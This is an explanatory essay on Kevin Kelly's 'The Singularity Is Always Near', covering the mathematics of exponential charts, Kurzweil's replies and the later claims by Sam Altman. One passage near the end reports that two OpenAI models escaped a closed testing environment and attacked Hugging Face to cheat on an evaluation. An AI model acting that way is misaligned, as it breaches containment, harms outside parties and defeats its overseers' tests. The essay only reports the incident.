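# Kevin Kelly's "The Singularity Is Always Near": the argument from exponential curves and the replies to it

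## What did Kelly argue, and against whom?

*The Singularity Is Always Near* is an essay by the American writer Kevin Kelly, who posted it on his blog in early 2006 and again, almost unchanged, in early 2026. It is about the technological singularity, a proposed future period of technological change too fast or too deep to see past, which writers usually tie to machines smarter than people. Kelly accepts that technology is speeding up but disputes the idea of a special date at which everything changes. He argues that people living on an accelerating curve will always see such a date just ahead.

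Kelly (born 1952) helped launch the technology magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to the biographical note to his Edge piece *The Technium* (2014). He coined the word "technium", which is also the name of his blog. Kelly (2010) defines it in *What Technology Wants* as the sum of all technologies, including the society, the culture of tools and the self-reinforcing system that creates them. The book grew out of ideas he first tried out online, and the singularity essay was part of that process.

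Kelly was answering *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book by the inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. He had begun as an admirer. In a review reproduced in the blog post *Kurzweil* (18 January 2006), he predicted that the book would be among the most cited of the decade. He also called its claims "outrageous" and said that such a well-documented case required an equally serious response.

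Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same. Suppose the computing power a thousand dollars buys doubles every two years, growing about 41 percent a year. One unit becomes 2 after two years, 32 after ten, 1,024 after twenty and a little over a million after forty. The amount after *t* years is 2^(*t*/2), which becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

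Kurzweil found growth of this kind across information technology and extended it forward. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two best-known dates as 2029, for an AI able to do everything a human can, and 2045, for the Singularity, when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kelly puts Kurzweil's date for the Singularity at "about 2040". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviewing Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far*, gives it as 2045 "or somewhere around then", so Kelly is about five years early, though this doesn't affect his argument.

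Kelly also wrote that Kurzweil had reached his date through "a very crude comparison" of neurons with transistors. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this an oversimplification. He had made four separate estimates of the computation needed to simulate all regions of the human brain, which fell between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he had used the highest figure to be conservative. These estimates covered only the hardware. For the software, he relied on a forecast that scientists would work out the brain's principles of operation within about twenty years.

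### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which has at least three meanings in this literature.

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is mathematical. It is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* puts it, the graph "veers off towards infinity". For example, the function 1/(1 − *t*) equals 1 at *t* = 0, 2 at *t* = 0.5, 4 at *t* = 0.75 and 8 at *t* = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before *t* = 1, where the function has no value. Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth of this kind has a pole, the date at which the formula becomes infinite.

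A second meaning is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because they tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". This kind of singularity only requires change to outrun the ability of people living before it to forecast it, and nothing has to become infinite.

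The third meaning is an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Philosophers now tend to use the term in roughly this way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon surpass the intelligence of an ordinary person by orders of magnitude.

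Any one of these meanings can hold without the others. An intelligence explosion could be very fast and still stay finite, and the future could become unpredictable for reasons unrelated to machine intelligence. Vinge joined two of the meanings by treating superhuman intelligence as the cause and an unpredictable future as the effect. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam had reported a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

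Kelly also brings infinity into his retelling, describing Vinge's loop of computers designing better computers as a rising curve that "appears to approach the straight up limit of infinity". Vinge's 1993 paper has no such curve. He wrote of "an exponential runaway", and an exponential never reaches infinity. Vinge (2005) stated explicitly in his slides *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, from the year before Kelly's essay, that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

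Kelly traces the term to physics and says that Vinge took his metaphor from black holes, which is partly right. Vinge's 1993 paper does not mention black holes, and von Neumann's phrase "essential singularity" is a standard mathematical term older than the name "black hole". But Vinge had used the comparison ten years earlier in a short article for the magazine *Omni*, the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He predicted a change in human history as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. His 2005 slides give analogies with both mathematics and physics as sources.

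Kelly's physics is less accurate. He describes the singularity of a black hole as a threshold past which nothing about an object, "including information", can escape. That threshold is the event horizon, the boundary of the black hole. The singularity lies at the center, where the equations give an infinite density. Kurzweil based his reply on this distinction. He wrote that his metaphor had always been the event horizon, where densities are large but finite and it is hard to see in from outside, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

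### The four objections

Kelly thought that the "Kurzweilian version" of the singularity rested on a great many assumptions, some of them misleading, though he allowed that parts of the idea do capture how technology changes. He made four objections, in this order:

1. A singularity of AI "in no way" ensures immortality.
2. Intelligence may not be infinitely expandable from where humans now stand. Bootstrapping, in which one mind makes a smarter one and that mind makes a smarter one still, requires a first mind good enough to start the chain, and human minds may not be good enough.
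3. The mathematical singularity is an illusion of charts. On any exponential curve, the point where growth seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now".
4. People inside a great technological transition cannot perceive it. They can recognize it only afterwards, from the new level that it has brought them to.

Kelly calls his fourth objection, about perception, "most important", although the third, about charts, supplied his title and has drawn much of the argument since. If the third is right, no moment on the curve is special. The fourth accepts that something momentous happens, since Kelly writes that "the coming phase shift to another level is real", and denies only that anyone will notice at the time. The objections also apply to different meanings of "singularity". Doubts about bootstrapping apply to Good's intelligence explosion, while the objection about charts applies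 to a singularity inferred from the shape of a curve.

### Immortality and the Rapture

The objection about immortality differs from the other three because it concerns what a singularity would bring and leaves open whether one will occur. As Kelly tells it, Kurzweil and others expect that superintelligence will allow people to download their minds, migrate them, or repair them forever. On this account, anyone who can stay alive until about 2040 will be able to live forever. The paraphrase is blunt, but it has a basis in Kurzweil's work, since he had already written a book with Terry Grossman titled *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

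Kelly gives three reasons for doubt. Human selves "may not be very portable", so the person who came out of the transfer might not be the one who went in. People may not find engineered, everlasting bodies very appealing. And superintelligence alone may not be enough to overcome bodily death *quickly*. Kelly argued this last and most concrete point elsewhere: an intelligence cannot reach such a result by thought alone, because it would need experiments on many generations of living organisms, and those take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Immortality would still be possible, but people alive on the day of the singularity could not be sure that it would save them, and that assurance is what gives the date its personal importance.

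Kurzweil did not address this objection in his reply. The objection has little force against Vinge, who never offered the guarantee. His 1993 paper listed the physical extinction of the human race as a possible outcome. Even in the best case, with immortality achievable, he saw a problem similar to Kelly's worry about portable selves. A mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. It might then have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

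Just before the numbered objections, Kelly compares the singularity with the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that when Jesus returns he will lift believers out of their ordinary lives and make them immortal without their having to die. Each is a single event, expected in the near future, that gives people repaired bodies and enlarged minds. Kelly found the two hopes "almost identical". He adds that some critics call the singularity "the Spike" to hint at this apocalyptic moment. That explanation seems mistaken, because *The Spike* is the title of a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, and *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) discusses Vinge's theory and the rapid growth of computing power, which suits a name taken from the shape of a graph better than one alluding to the Rapture.

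A likeness between two hopes cannot show that either is false, and Kelly does not list the comparison among his objections. It works better as a warning about motive, because a forecast that its believers will escape death within their own lifetimes deserves more checking than one from which they would gain nothing.

Kelly is a religious believer himself, so the comparison does not come from hostility to religion. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kelly dates his faith to an experience in Jerusalem on an Easter morning. In that conversation, Kelly extended the comparison to predictions of doom. He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems.

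### From 2006 to 2026

The essay is undated, but Kelly almost certainly posted it between mid-February and the beginning of May 2006. Its main chart has the file name 200602141919, which looks like a timestamp for the evening of 14 February 2006, and Kurzweil's reply is dated 3 May 2006. Kelly later added an update with drawings by Philip Winston, who had illustrated the same idea about steepness.

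Kelly reposted *The Singularity Is Always Near* twenty years later on the newsletter platform Substack. A reader's comment there cites a news article of 31 January 2026, which fits a repost at about that time. In a new preface, Kelly says he is reposting the piece because people still believe they are living through a technological singularity, which he considers "an ongoing illusion". He writes that the singularity will always seem about to happen, even if the real shift has already taken place.

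Apart from the preface, Kelly changed very little. He replaced "There's a visceral sense we are experiencing a singularity-like event" with "We seem to be experiencing" one, and corrected a few slips. He also added one full sentence after a story about cavemen who fail to notice that they have begun to talk, saying that the scene could never happen "because singularities are not visible while they happen, only in retrospect". Both the preface and the new sentence strengthen the objection about perception, which he had called the most important in 2006.

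Kelly left the rest unchanged, including the date "about 2040" and a passage about the charts that people will draw "a thousand years from now", in 3006. He also kept the chart of major events in the history of life and technology, with its line extended to the present, as support for his claim about curves. Kurzweil had told him in May 2006 that this extension was "utterly invalid", and Kelly reprinted it without answering the objection.

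## Does an exponential curve look steep wherever you stand?

Kelly's third objection is correct about exponential curves. But the chart he used to illustrate it does not show exponential growth, and his argument works for that chart only if each generation draws up its own list of important events.

### Why the steep part moves

A quantity that doubles every two years can again be written as *f*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/2). Because exponents add, *f*(*t* + *s*) = *f*(*s*) × *f*(*t*). Moving *s* years along the curve therefore multiplies every value by the same number, *f*(*s*).

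People usually draw a chart so that the latest value just reaches the top, which means dividing every value by the latest one. The common factor then cancels. If the chart ends in year *T*, the height of the curve *u* years before the right-hand edge, as a fraction of the full height, is

*f*(*T* − *u*) / *f*(*T*) = 2^(−*u*/2)

and *T* no longer appears. The curve is halfway up the chart two years before the edge, a quarter of the way up four years before it, and only 3 percent of the way up ten years before it. This is as true of a chart that ends in 1906 as of one that ends in 2006.

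Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, soon before it turns explosive. But exponential growth has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. A graph of it does have a bend, and anyone can calculate where the bend falls.

Suppose the chart is square and covers *W* years, and call the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees the bend. A quantity that doubles every two years grows each year at a rate of about 0.347 times its current value (half the natural logarithm of 2). The slope on paper *u* years before the right edge is then 0.347 × *W* × 2^(−*u*/2), which equals 1 at the bend. On a 50-year chart, the bend comes about 8.2 years before the edge, so a chart ending in 2006 bends around 1998 and one ending in 2026 bends around 2018. On a 20-year chart, it comes about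 5.6 years before the edge, so the same data ending in 2026 would seem to bend around 2020.

The vertical scale also affects where an exponential curve appears to turn sharply upward. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the same exponential four times with different vertical scales, and this apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

Philip Winston's drawings, which Kelly added to his essay, make the same point. In the first panel, the curve of progress becomes almost vertical thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve by ten years at a time. In each new panel, the stretch that used to look vertical lies nearly flat along the bottom, and a new stretch at the right looks almost vertical. If the quantity doubles every two years, the value at the top of one panel is about 3 percent of the way up the next, and 0.1 percent of the way up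 the one after that.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2004) made this argument before Kelly, in a comment under his own blog post, *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock*. He argued that if you plot the data again five years later, the knee of the curve will have moved five years too. He thought this explained why successful companies tend to point to some recent event, usually their own founding or first product, as the moment when everything took off. His post nonetheless relays, with approval, Kurzweil's forecast that the next twenty years would bring as much technological progress as the whole twentieth century. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he thought the level it reaches could still transform the world.

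An exponential looks equally steep from every date, but it looks very steep only on a chart that covers many doublings. It has a fixed time constant, here the two-year doubling time, so it is not "scale-free", meaning identical at every magnification. The explainer *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* uses an imaginary quantity that grows by half every year from 1900 to 2100. Every twenty-year slice has the same shape, flat at first and then steep. But the slice from 2023 to 2025 is almost a straight line, and the one from 2020 to 2100 looks flat until the 2090s. If growth is slow, the steep part may never appear. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year, drawn on a square 50-year chart with a vertical axis that starts at zero, does not quite reach 45 degrees even at the right-hand edge.

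### Two mistakes in Kelly's version

Kelly writes that an exponential drawn on an ordinary chart has an "infinite slope" at whatever point the chart ends, and he concludes from Winston's drawings that every point on the curve "is a singularity". No point on it is a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the slope is always a fixed multiple of the current value, which is finite. Even on the 50-year chart, the line meets the right-hand edge at about 87 degrees. Kurzweil had been more careful, writing that growth rates would come to look "essentially vertical" but "will still be finite". This correction doesn't defeat Kelly's argument, which only requires the curve to look nearly vertical.

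Kelly's other mistake, which has larger consequences, is to say that exponential growth makes a straight line on a log-log graph, where both axes are logarithmic. It makes a straight line on a semi-log graph, where only the quantity is on a logarithmic scale and time is on an ordinary one. The logarithm of 2^(*t*/2) is *t* multiplied by a constant, so equal steps in time give equal steps in height. On a log-log graph, an exponential bends, while power laws such as *y* = *kx* or *y* = *k*/*x* make straight lines.

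Kelly adds that "ANY log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at Time 0", but this isn't true of every function. If major inventions had always arrived twenty years apart, a log-log graph of the gaps between them would be a horizontal line with no singularity.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly reproduced "Countdown to Singularity", a log-log graph from Kurzweil's book that shows major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event. The origin of life, which came two billion years before complex cells, is at the top left. The personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web, is at the bottom right. The points in between fall close to a straight line.

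That line means each gap is roughly proportional to the time remaining before the chart's zero date. Suppose the proportion is one half. An event 200 years before the zero date is followed by another 100 years later, then the next after 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on. These gaps add up to 200 years, so the rate of events has a pole at the zero date, meaning it grows without limit as that date approaches, just as 1/(1 − *t*) does as *t* approaches 1. Kurzweil measured time back from the present, so the pole falls in the present.

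In September 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Drum believed Kurzweil's main forecast, including human-level machine intelligence in about twenty years. He objected that the chart implied the Singularity was imminent, while the book placed it forty years away.

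In an email that Drum published, Kurzweil said that it "isn't valid to extend a log-log plot" and that the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past. A forecast needs time on a linear axis, he said, and he had drawn such a chart for the spread of inventions from the telephone to the cell phone. In his May 2006 reply to Kelly, he repeated the point and added that even a straight line on a semi-log chart may be extended only after checking that the growth will not reach a limit.

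He is right that the line cannot run into the future. A logarithmic axis has no zero or negative numbers, so it cannot show future dates. But it can show last month, and Drum took the line no further than that. If the pattern held for billions of years and broke down in the last thirty, then either the acceleration slowed or the line was never a reliable law. The reply also makes the chart's title strange because, as Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) observed, calling it a countdown plainly suggests that the present or the next few decades are special.

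A switch to a semi-log chart cannot preserve the same history either. Kurzweil says that the rate of major innovation is "right now doubling every decade". If it had always doubled every decade, the fourteen-year gap after the personal computer would imply a gap of about 14,000 years a century earlier, in the 1870s, where his chart has a few decades. The events on his chart follow a hyperbola, which has no fixed doubling time. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed the hyperbolic pattern for a closely related list.

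### What Benjamin Franklin would have drawn

Kelly also missed this difference between exponential and hyperbolic curves, so his best-known example fails. He writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown a singularity happening in 1800. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who drew the graph. The claim would hold for a true exponential, which has the same shape whatever date you view it from. But a hyperbola goes to infinity at a fixed date, so its shape changes as the observer moves away from that date.

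If each gap between events is half the time remaining to 2005, then the gap in 1800, with 205 years to go, is about 100 years. The table compares the gaps that Franklin would have plotted from this pattern with the gaps that would have put a singularity in his own day.

| Years before 1800 | Gap to the next event | Gap needed for a pole in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 5,100 years | 5,000 years |
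| 1,000 | about 600 years | 500 years |
| 100 | about 150 years | 50 years |
| 10 | about 108 years | 5 years |

The two columns agree closely for the distant past. Franklin's line would have flattened out at about a century as it neared his own time, and he would have had no reason to expect a singularity that year.

Real dates give the same result. Korotayev reprints a list of 27 milestones by Modis, dated in years before 2000. From the invention of agriculture to the arrival of modern physics, each gap between milestones is 41 to 63 percent of the time then remaining to 2000, which is why the chart looks straight. If the remaining time is counted to 1800 instead, the proportion rises to 73 percent for the invention of zero and decimals and 93 percent for the Renaissance. The pattern breaks at the Industrial Revolution, which Modis dates to 1775. A line with its pole in 1800 would put the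 next milestone about twelve years later, but the list puts it in 1900.

Kelly could still be right about Franklin for another reason. Franklin would have made his own list rather than used one compiled two centuries later, and his would probably have been full of recent events.

A Technology Liberation Front post imagines someone making such a chart in 1906. The list might include the printing press (450 years earlier), steam engine (200), railroad (100), telegraph (70), telephone (30) and radio (12). The post jokingly concludes, "Looks to me like humans were going to transcend biology around 1945!" The gap between each invention and the next is 30 to 60 percent of the time from the earlier one to 1906, and the proportions are much the same on the modern list when measured to 2000. Kurzweil's chart leaves out the railroad and the telegraph, and it treats "telephone, electricity, radio" as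 a single event. If that event were split into three, about fifteen years apart, the points would no longer fit his line.

### Who chose the milestones?

A straight line can therefore come from the way people choose events. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the derivation. Someone who wants to cover a very long history but also include some recent events might naturally use a timeline with marks at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on, and spread events evenly along it. On this logarithmic scale, even spacing means that each event is a fixed number of times as old as the next. The gap between two successive events is then a fixed fraction of their distance from the present, which is the pattern in Kurzweil's chart, and it appears whether or not history sped up.

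Recent technology has clearly changed faster than stone tools did, and both blog posts accept some real acceleration. But the derivation shows that we can't infer a law of history from the straightness of the line. A log-log chart also makes large deviations look small. When its scales cover nine powers of ten, doubling a gap moves its point by only about 3 percent of the axis's length.

The chart's older events have a similar problem because they follow the line of descent that leads to humans. Mammals, primates and hominids are nested groups, which become narrower and more recent as they approach a single living species. The ancestry of cows would give a similar sequence.

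The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were only a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrary milestones. Kurzweil answered in 2005 that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because fifteen different lists showed the same trend. His source notes for the chart, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite fossil studies, an encyclopedia of science and technology, and the Computer History Museum's timeline. These sources can confirm when events happened, but not that the listed events belong there and others do not.

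The fifteen lists came from Modis. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he had collected thirteen sets of milestones, 302 dates in all, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which fits the history of the universe into a single year. He sorted the dates into intervals that grow logarithmically wider toward the past, and chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of dates. He then treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. Modis said the clusters had become obvious when he plotted the data in other ways. Even so, choosing one milestone per logarithmic interval is very close to the procedure that automatically produces a straight line.

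Modis had the least data on the last few events, the only ones that can show when a pole might occur. Moving the zero date from 2005 to 2045 changes the distance to the invention of agriculture by less than half a percent, so ancient events are almost no help. Of the twelve lists Modis took from other people, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorted the spacing of recent events. Modis added a list of his own, partly to fill this gap.

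Modis was dismayed by what Kurzweil built on his work. In *The Singularity Myth*, he wrote that two of his fourteen data sets were not independent of the rest: his own, which consisted of guesses, and one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, which came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others.

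Later events have not settled the matter, because someone still has to decide what counts as a milestone. In a later update to the 2002 article, Modis notes that the accelerating trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. A defender of the trend could nominate the smartphone or deep learning. Modis's rival forecast in the same update, based on slowing growth, put the next milestone around 2033. But his newest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), gives artificial intelligence, big data and social media as that milestone and dates it to 2023. He has also changed the dates and order of much older milestones. His earlier list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago, whereas the new one puts fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. Modis acknowledges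 the "inherent subjectivity in choosing milestones" and says he offset it by consulting Nobel laureates and other reputable sources.

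## Can a smooth curve hide a real turning point, and would people notice it?

In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, and even that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he argued that growth at a constant rate can still have explosive effects once it reaches "transformative levels".

His example was the growth of the Arpanet, the research network that became the Internet. It doubled in a year from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then grew to 40,000 and 80,000, but only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. Both periods contain three doublings, so they look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far larger consequences.

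### Why a threshold stays put

Kelly's argument about charts depends on redrawing the chart so that the latest value reaches the top, which makes every earlier value look smaller. But redrawing doesn't change how a value compares with something outside the chart. A network of 10,000 computers is tiny next to the world's population, while a network of 80 million is not. If people compare a growing quantity with something fixed, such as the capacity of a human brain, one level on the curve matters more than the others, and the curve reaches it on a definite date.

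Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and must grow a thousandfold before some important machine becomes possible. This takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. After the first five years, the quantity is 5.7 times its starting value and must still grow 177-fold, which takes another 15 years. The table tracks both this threshold and the apparent bend in a 50-year chart that ends at the observer's date.

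| Years from the start | Quantity | Years left until it reaches 1,000 | Where the bend appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 8 years ago |
| 5 | 5.7 | 15 | 8 years ago |
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 8 years ago |
| 15 | 181 | 5 | 8 years ago |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0 | 8 years ago |

A rough way to tell an illusion from a forecast is to check whether the expected date keeps moving. The apparent bend in an exponential curve moves with the observer, so if the singularity is, as Kelly says, "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", its expected date should keep getting later. Kurzweil's date has stayed at 2045, which was forty years away when his book came out in 2005 and is nineteen years away now. By this test his date is a forecast, though it may still be wrong.

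### Which threshold?

Kurzweil's reply therefore limits Kelly's argument, but it also requires Kurzweil to say which level matters and why, and the curve shows neither. He chose 10 million nodes in hindsight. Someone looking at the same curve when there were 10,000 nodes could not have told whether the world would change at a million, a hundred million or never.

When growth is exponential, some errors in estimating a threshold have a fairly small effect on the predicted date. If capacity doubles every two years, a threshold ten times higher than expected delays the date by less than seven years. Kurzweil's estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain differ by a factor of 100, which shifts the date by about 13 years. An error in the growth rate can have a larger effect. If doubling took three years rather than two, a thousandfold rise would take 30 years instead of 20.

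It is harder to show that reaching this level would have the supposed effect. A computer with the raw power of a brain does nothing remarkable without suitable software, and Kurzweil expected much of that software to come from studying how the brain works. But the leading AI systems of 2026 came mainly from training very large networks on text and other data. His dates may still be right, but his reason for choosing that threshold needs some revision.

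The event horizon metaphor is weaker than the argument about thresholds. Kurzweil used it to say that seeing past the singularity is difficult but not impossible, because people can still infer something about life on the other side. But a limit on foresight can move. If forecasters can never see more than ten doublings ahead, the limit moves forward with them, like the horizon at sea, and Kelly's objection fully applies. A black hole's event horizon does have a definite location, but according to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing it, which fits Kelly's argument better than Kurzweil's.

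Kelly's essay also contains a threshold. In his second objection, about bootstrapping, he sorts minds into types. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but can't make one, a Type 2 mind can make an artificial mind but not a substantially smarter one, and a Type 3 mind can make one smart enough to make an even smarter one. He writes that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but still can't make a mind smarter than itself. He thought people might be Type 1. But if Type 3 minds are possible, reaching that level would be a real turning point even if intelligence rose smoothly.

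Kurzweil answered that chimps fall just below the threshold. He put the genetic difference between people and their primate ancestors at a few tens of thousands of bytes, enough for a bigger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a workable thumb. On his account, this small genetic change had enormous effects. But this is another example chosen in hindsight, because we know roughly where the threshold lay from the fact that our ancestors crossed it.

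### The neuron, the cavemen and the dreamer

Kelly's fourth objection is that people inside a real phase shift won't perceive it. He supports this mainly by comparison with the brain. He writes that, to a neuron, the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would look like a slow and continuous gathering of neurons, with no disruption. The mind exists at a higher level, and only something at that level can perceive it.

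Kelly thinks language and writing came about in the same way. He retells a friend's story about cavemen 100,000 years ago, in which one announces that they are all talking and the others suspect him of drinking. When Kelly described his idea to Esther Dyson, a technology investor and writer, she compared it to waking up, because dreamers don't know they could wake up but afterwards understand what happened. Kelly concluded that life over the next hundred years would seem ordinary. Things would speed up, but the speed would hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game".

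These comparisons don't establish that people would fail to notice a turning point. A neuron doesn't notice the mind because it doesn't notice anything, whereas people study the societies they belong to. Language probably developed over so many generations that nobody lived through much of the change, which could explain why nobody remarked on it. The cavemen have only just acquired the words for what is happening to them, but people facing a new technology already have words, as well as calendars and statistics.

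Dyson's example fits Kelly's claim best, but a sleeper recognizes the change within moments of waking, and some dreamers realize they are dreaming. "Only in retrospect" can mean seconds or centuries later. Kelly's claim is surprising only if the delay is long, and his reasoning about levels gives no way to estimate it. He also announces the phase shift in advance, from inside the transition, so he must think people can know something about a new level before they reach it, even if they can't picture it.

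Kelly gave a different account of the delay in *Thinkism*, posted on The Technium in late 2008. He imagines that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on the web on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that what happens the next day is "not much." The AI can think quickly, but experiments still take time, so the expected miracles fail to appear and the singularity seems to keep retreating. Then one day people realize that it has already happened. The AI came without the personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality that everyone was waiting for, and people took a long time to appreciate its actual benefits.

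In this story, people see the machine arrive but don't think of it as the singularity because they expected something else. That mistake is much more ordinary than a neuron's inability to perceive the mind, and it depends on the pace of events. If cures for most diseases arrived within a month, people would presumably notice.

A reply to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013), argues that results could come sooner than he thinks. A superintelligence could choose more useful experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. *Think Twice* cites the Second World War as a precedent, crediting those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. It puts the rate of innovation at three or four times the prewar rate, while admitting that the figure is subjective. The figure is probably too generous, since Britain had working radar before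 the war began. Even a fourfold speedup would fall far short of the overnight miracles that Kurzweil's critics describe, though people would certainly notice it.

### Kelly's concession

After Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader named Michael objected that its argument works for smooth exponentials but that phase transitions are different. In a phase transition, a system's organization changes abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For example, water can cool steadily from 20 °C with nothing in the temperature readings to indicate a change ahead, but at 0 °C it begins to freeze. Michael thought the question about the singularity was whether new forms of coordination would emerge that "reorganize everything below them".

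Kelly replied, "Michael, you are right." He said people, himself included, had confused the phase transition with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way of reaching it. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity.

This is a substantial concession because it limits the objection about charts to people who infer a singularity from the shape of a curve. Anyone who expects one because of a threshold or a reorganization can accept everything Kelly says about steepness. His fourth objection still stands, since he assumed a phase shift when he made it. But "any day now" fits oddly with his new preface, where he calls the technological singularity an ongoing illusion.

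The appeal to phase transitions has the same gap as Kurzweil's appeal to thresholds. Physicists can specify that water's molecules settle into a regular lattice when it freezes, but "new forms of coordination" is much vaguer. Without a measurable property of a society that would change, nobody could identify the transition, either during it or afterward.

### Announcements that it has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used Kelly's picture of the curve to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. Yet he opens the essay by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

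The curve can't support Altman's announcement, because it would have looked the same in any other year. His better evidence was that AI had begun to help researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". That is a claim about a threshold, and people can check it without considering how steep the curve is.

Altman also offered a simpler reason why a singularity might feel ordinary: people get used to things. They are amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable". On this view, people notice each advance but then stop being impressed by it.

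The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought the early part of the curve was less reassuring than this suggests. He argued that the world will look weird once superintelligence is built, not when we are merely close to building it. He also doubted that people had got used to AI. He thought they were mostly too busy to find out what it could do, and ignored whatever they hadn't learned about. If he is right, the calm of 2025 is weak evidence about how a later, larger change would feel.

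In July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quoted Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed with Altman. Jackson said that a singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

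Altman and Jackson did not disagree about what the models did, but they defined the singularity differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) used a third definition, the point at which the technology can improve itself. The same technology could meet one of these definitions and fail another on the same day, even if everyone knew all the facts.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported that Altman agreed with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve" of the singularity. He said this on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, a little over four months after placing himself inside it. In eighteen months he had placed himself past the event horizon, then inside the singularity, then just before it. He may have meant slightly different things each time, but this is very close to what Kelly predicted, a singularity that always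 seems to be about now. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, which makes it easy to keep moving the date.

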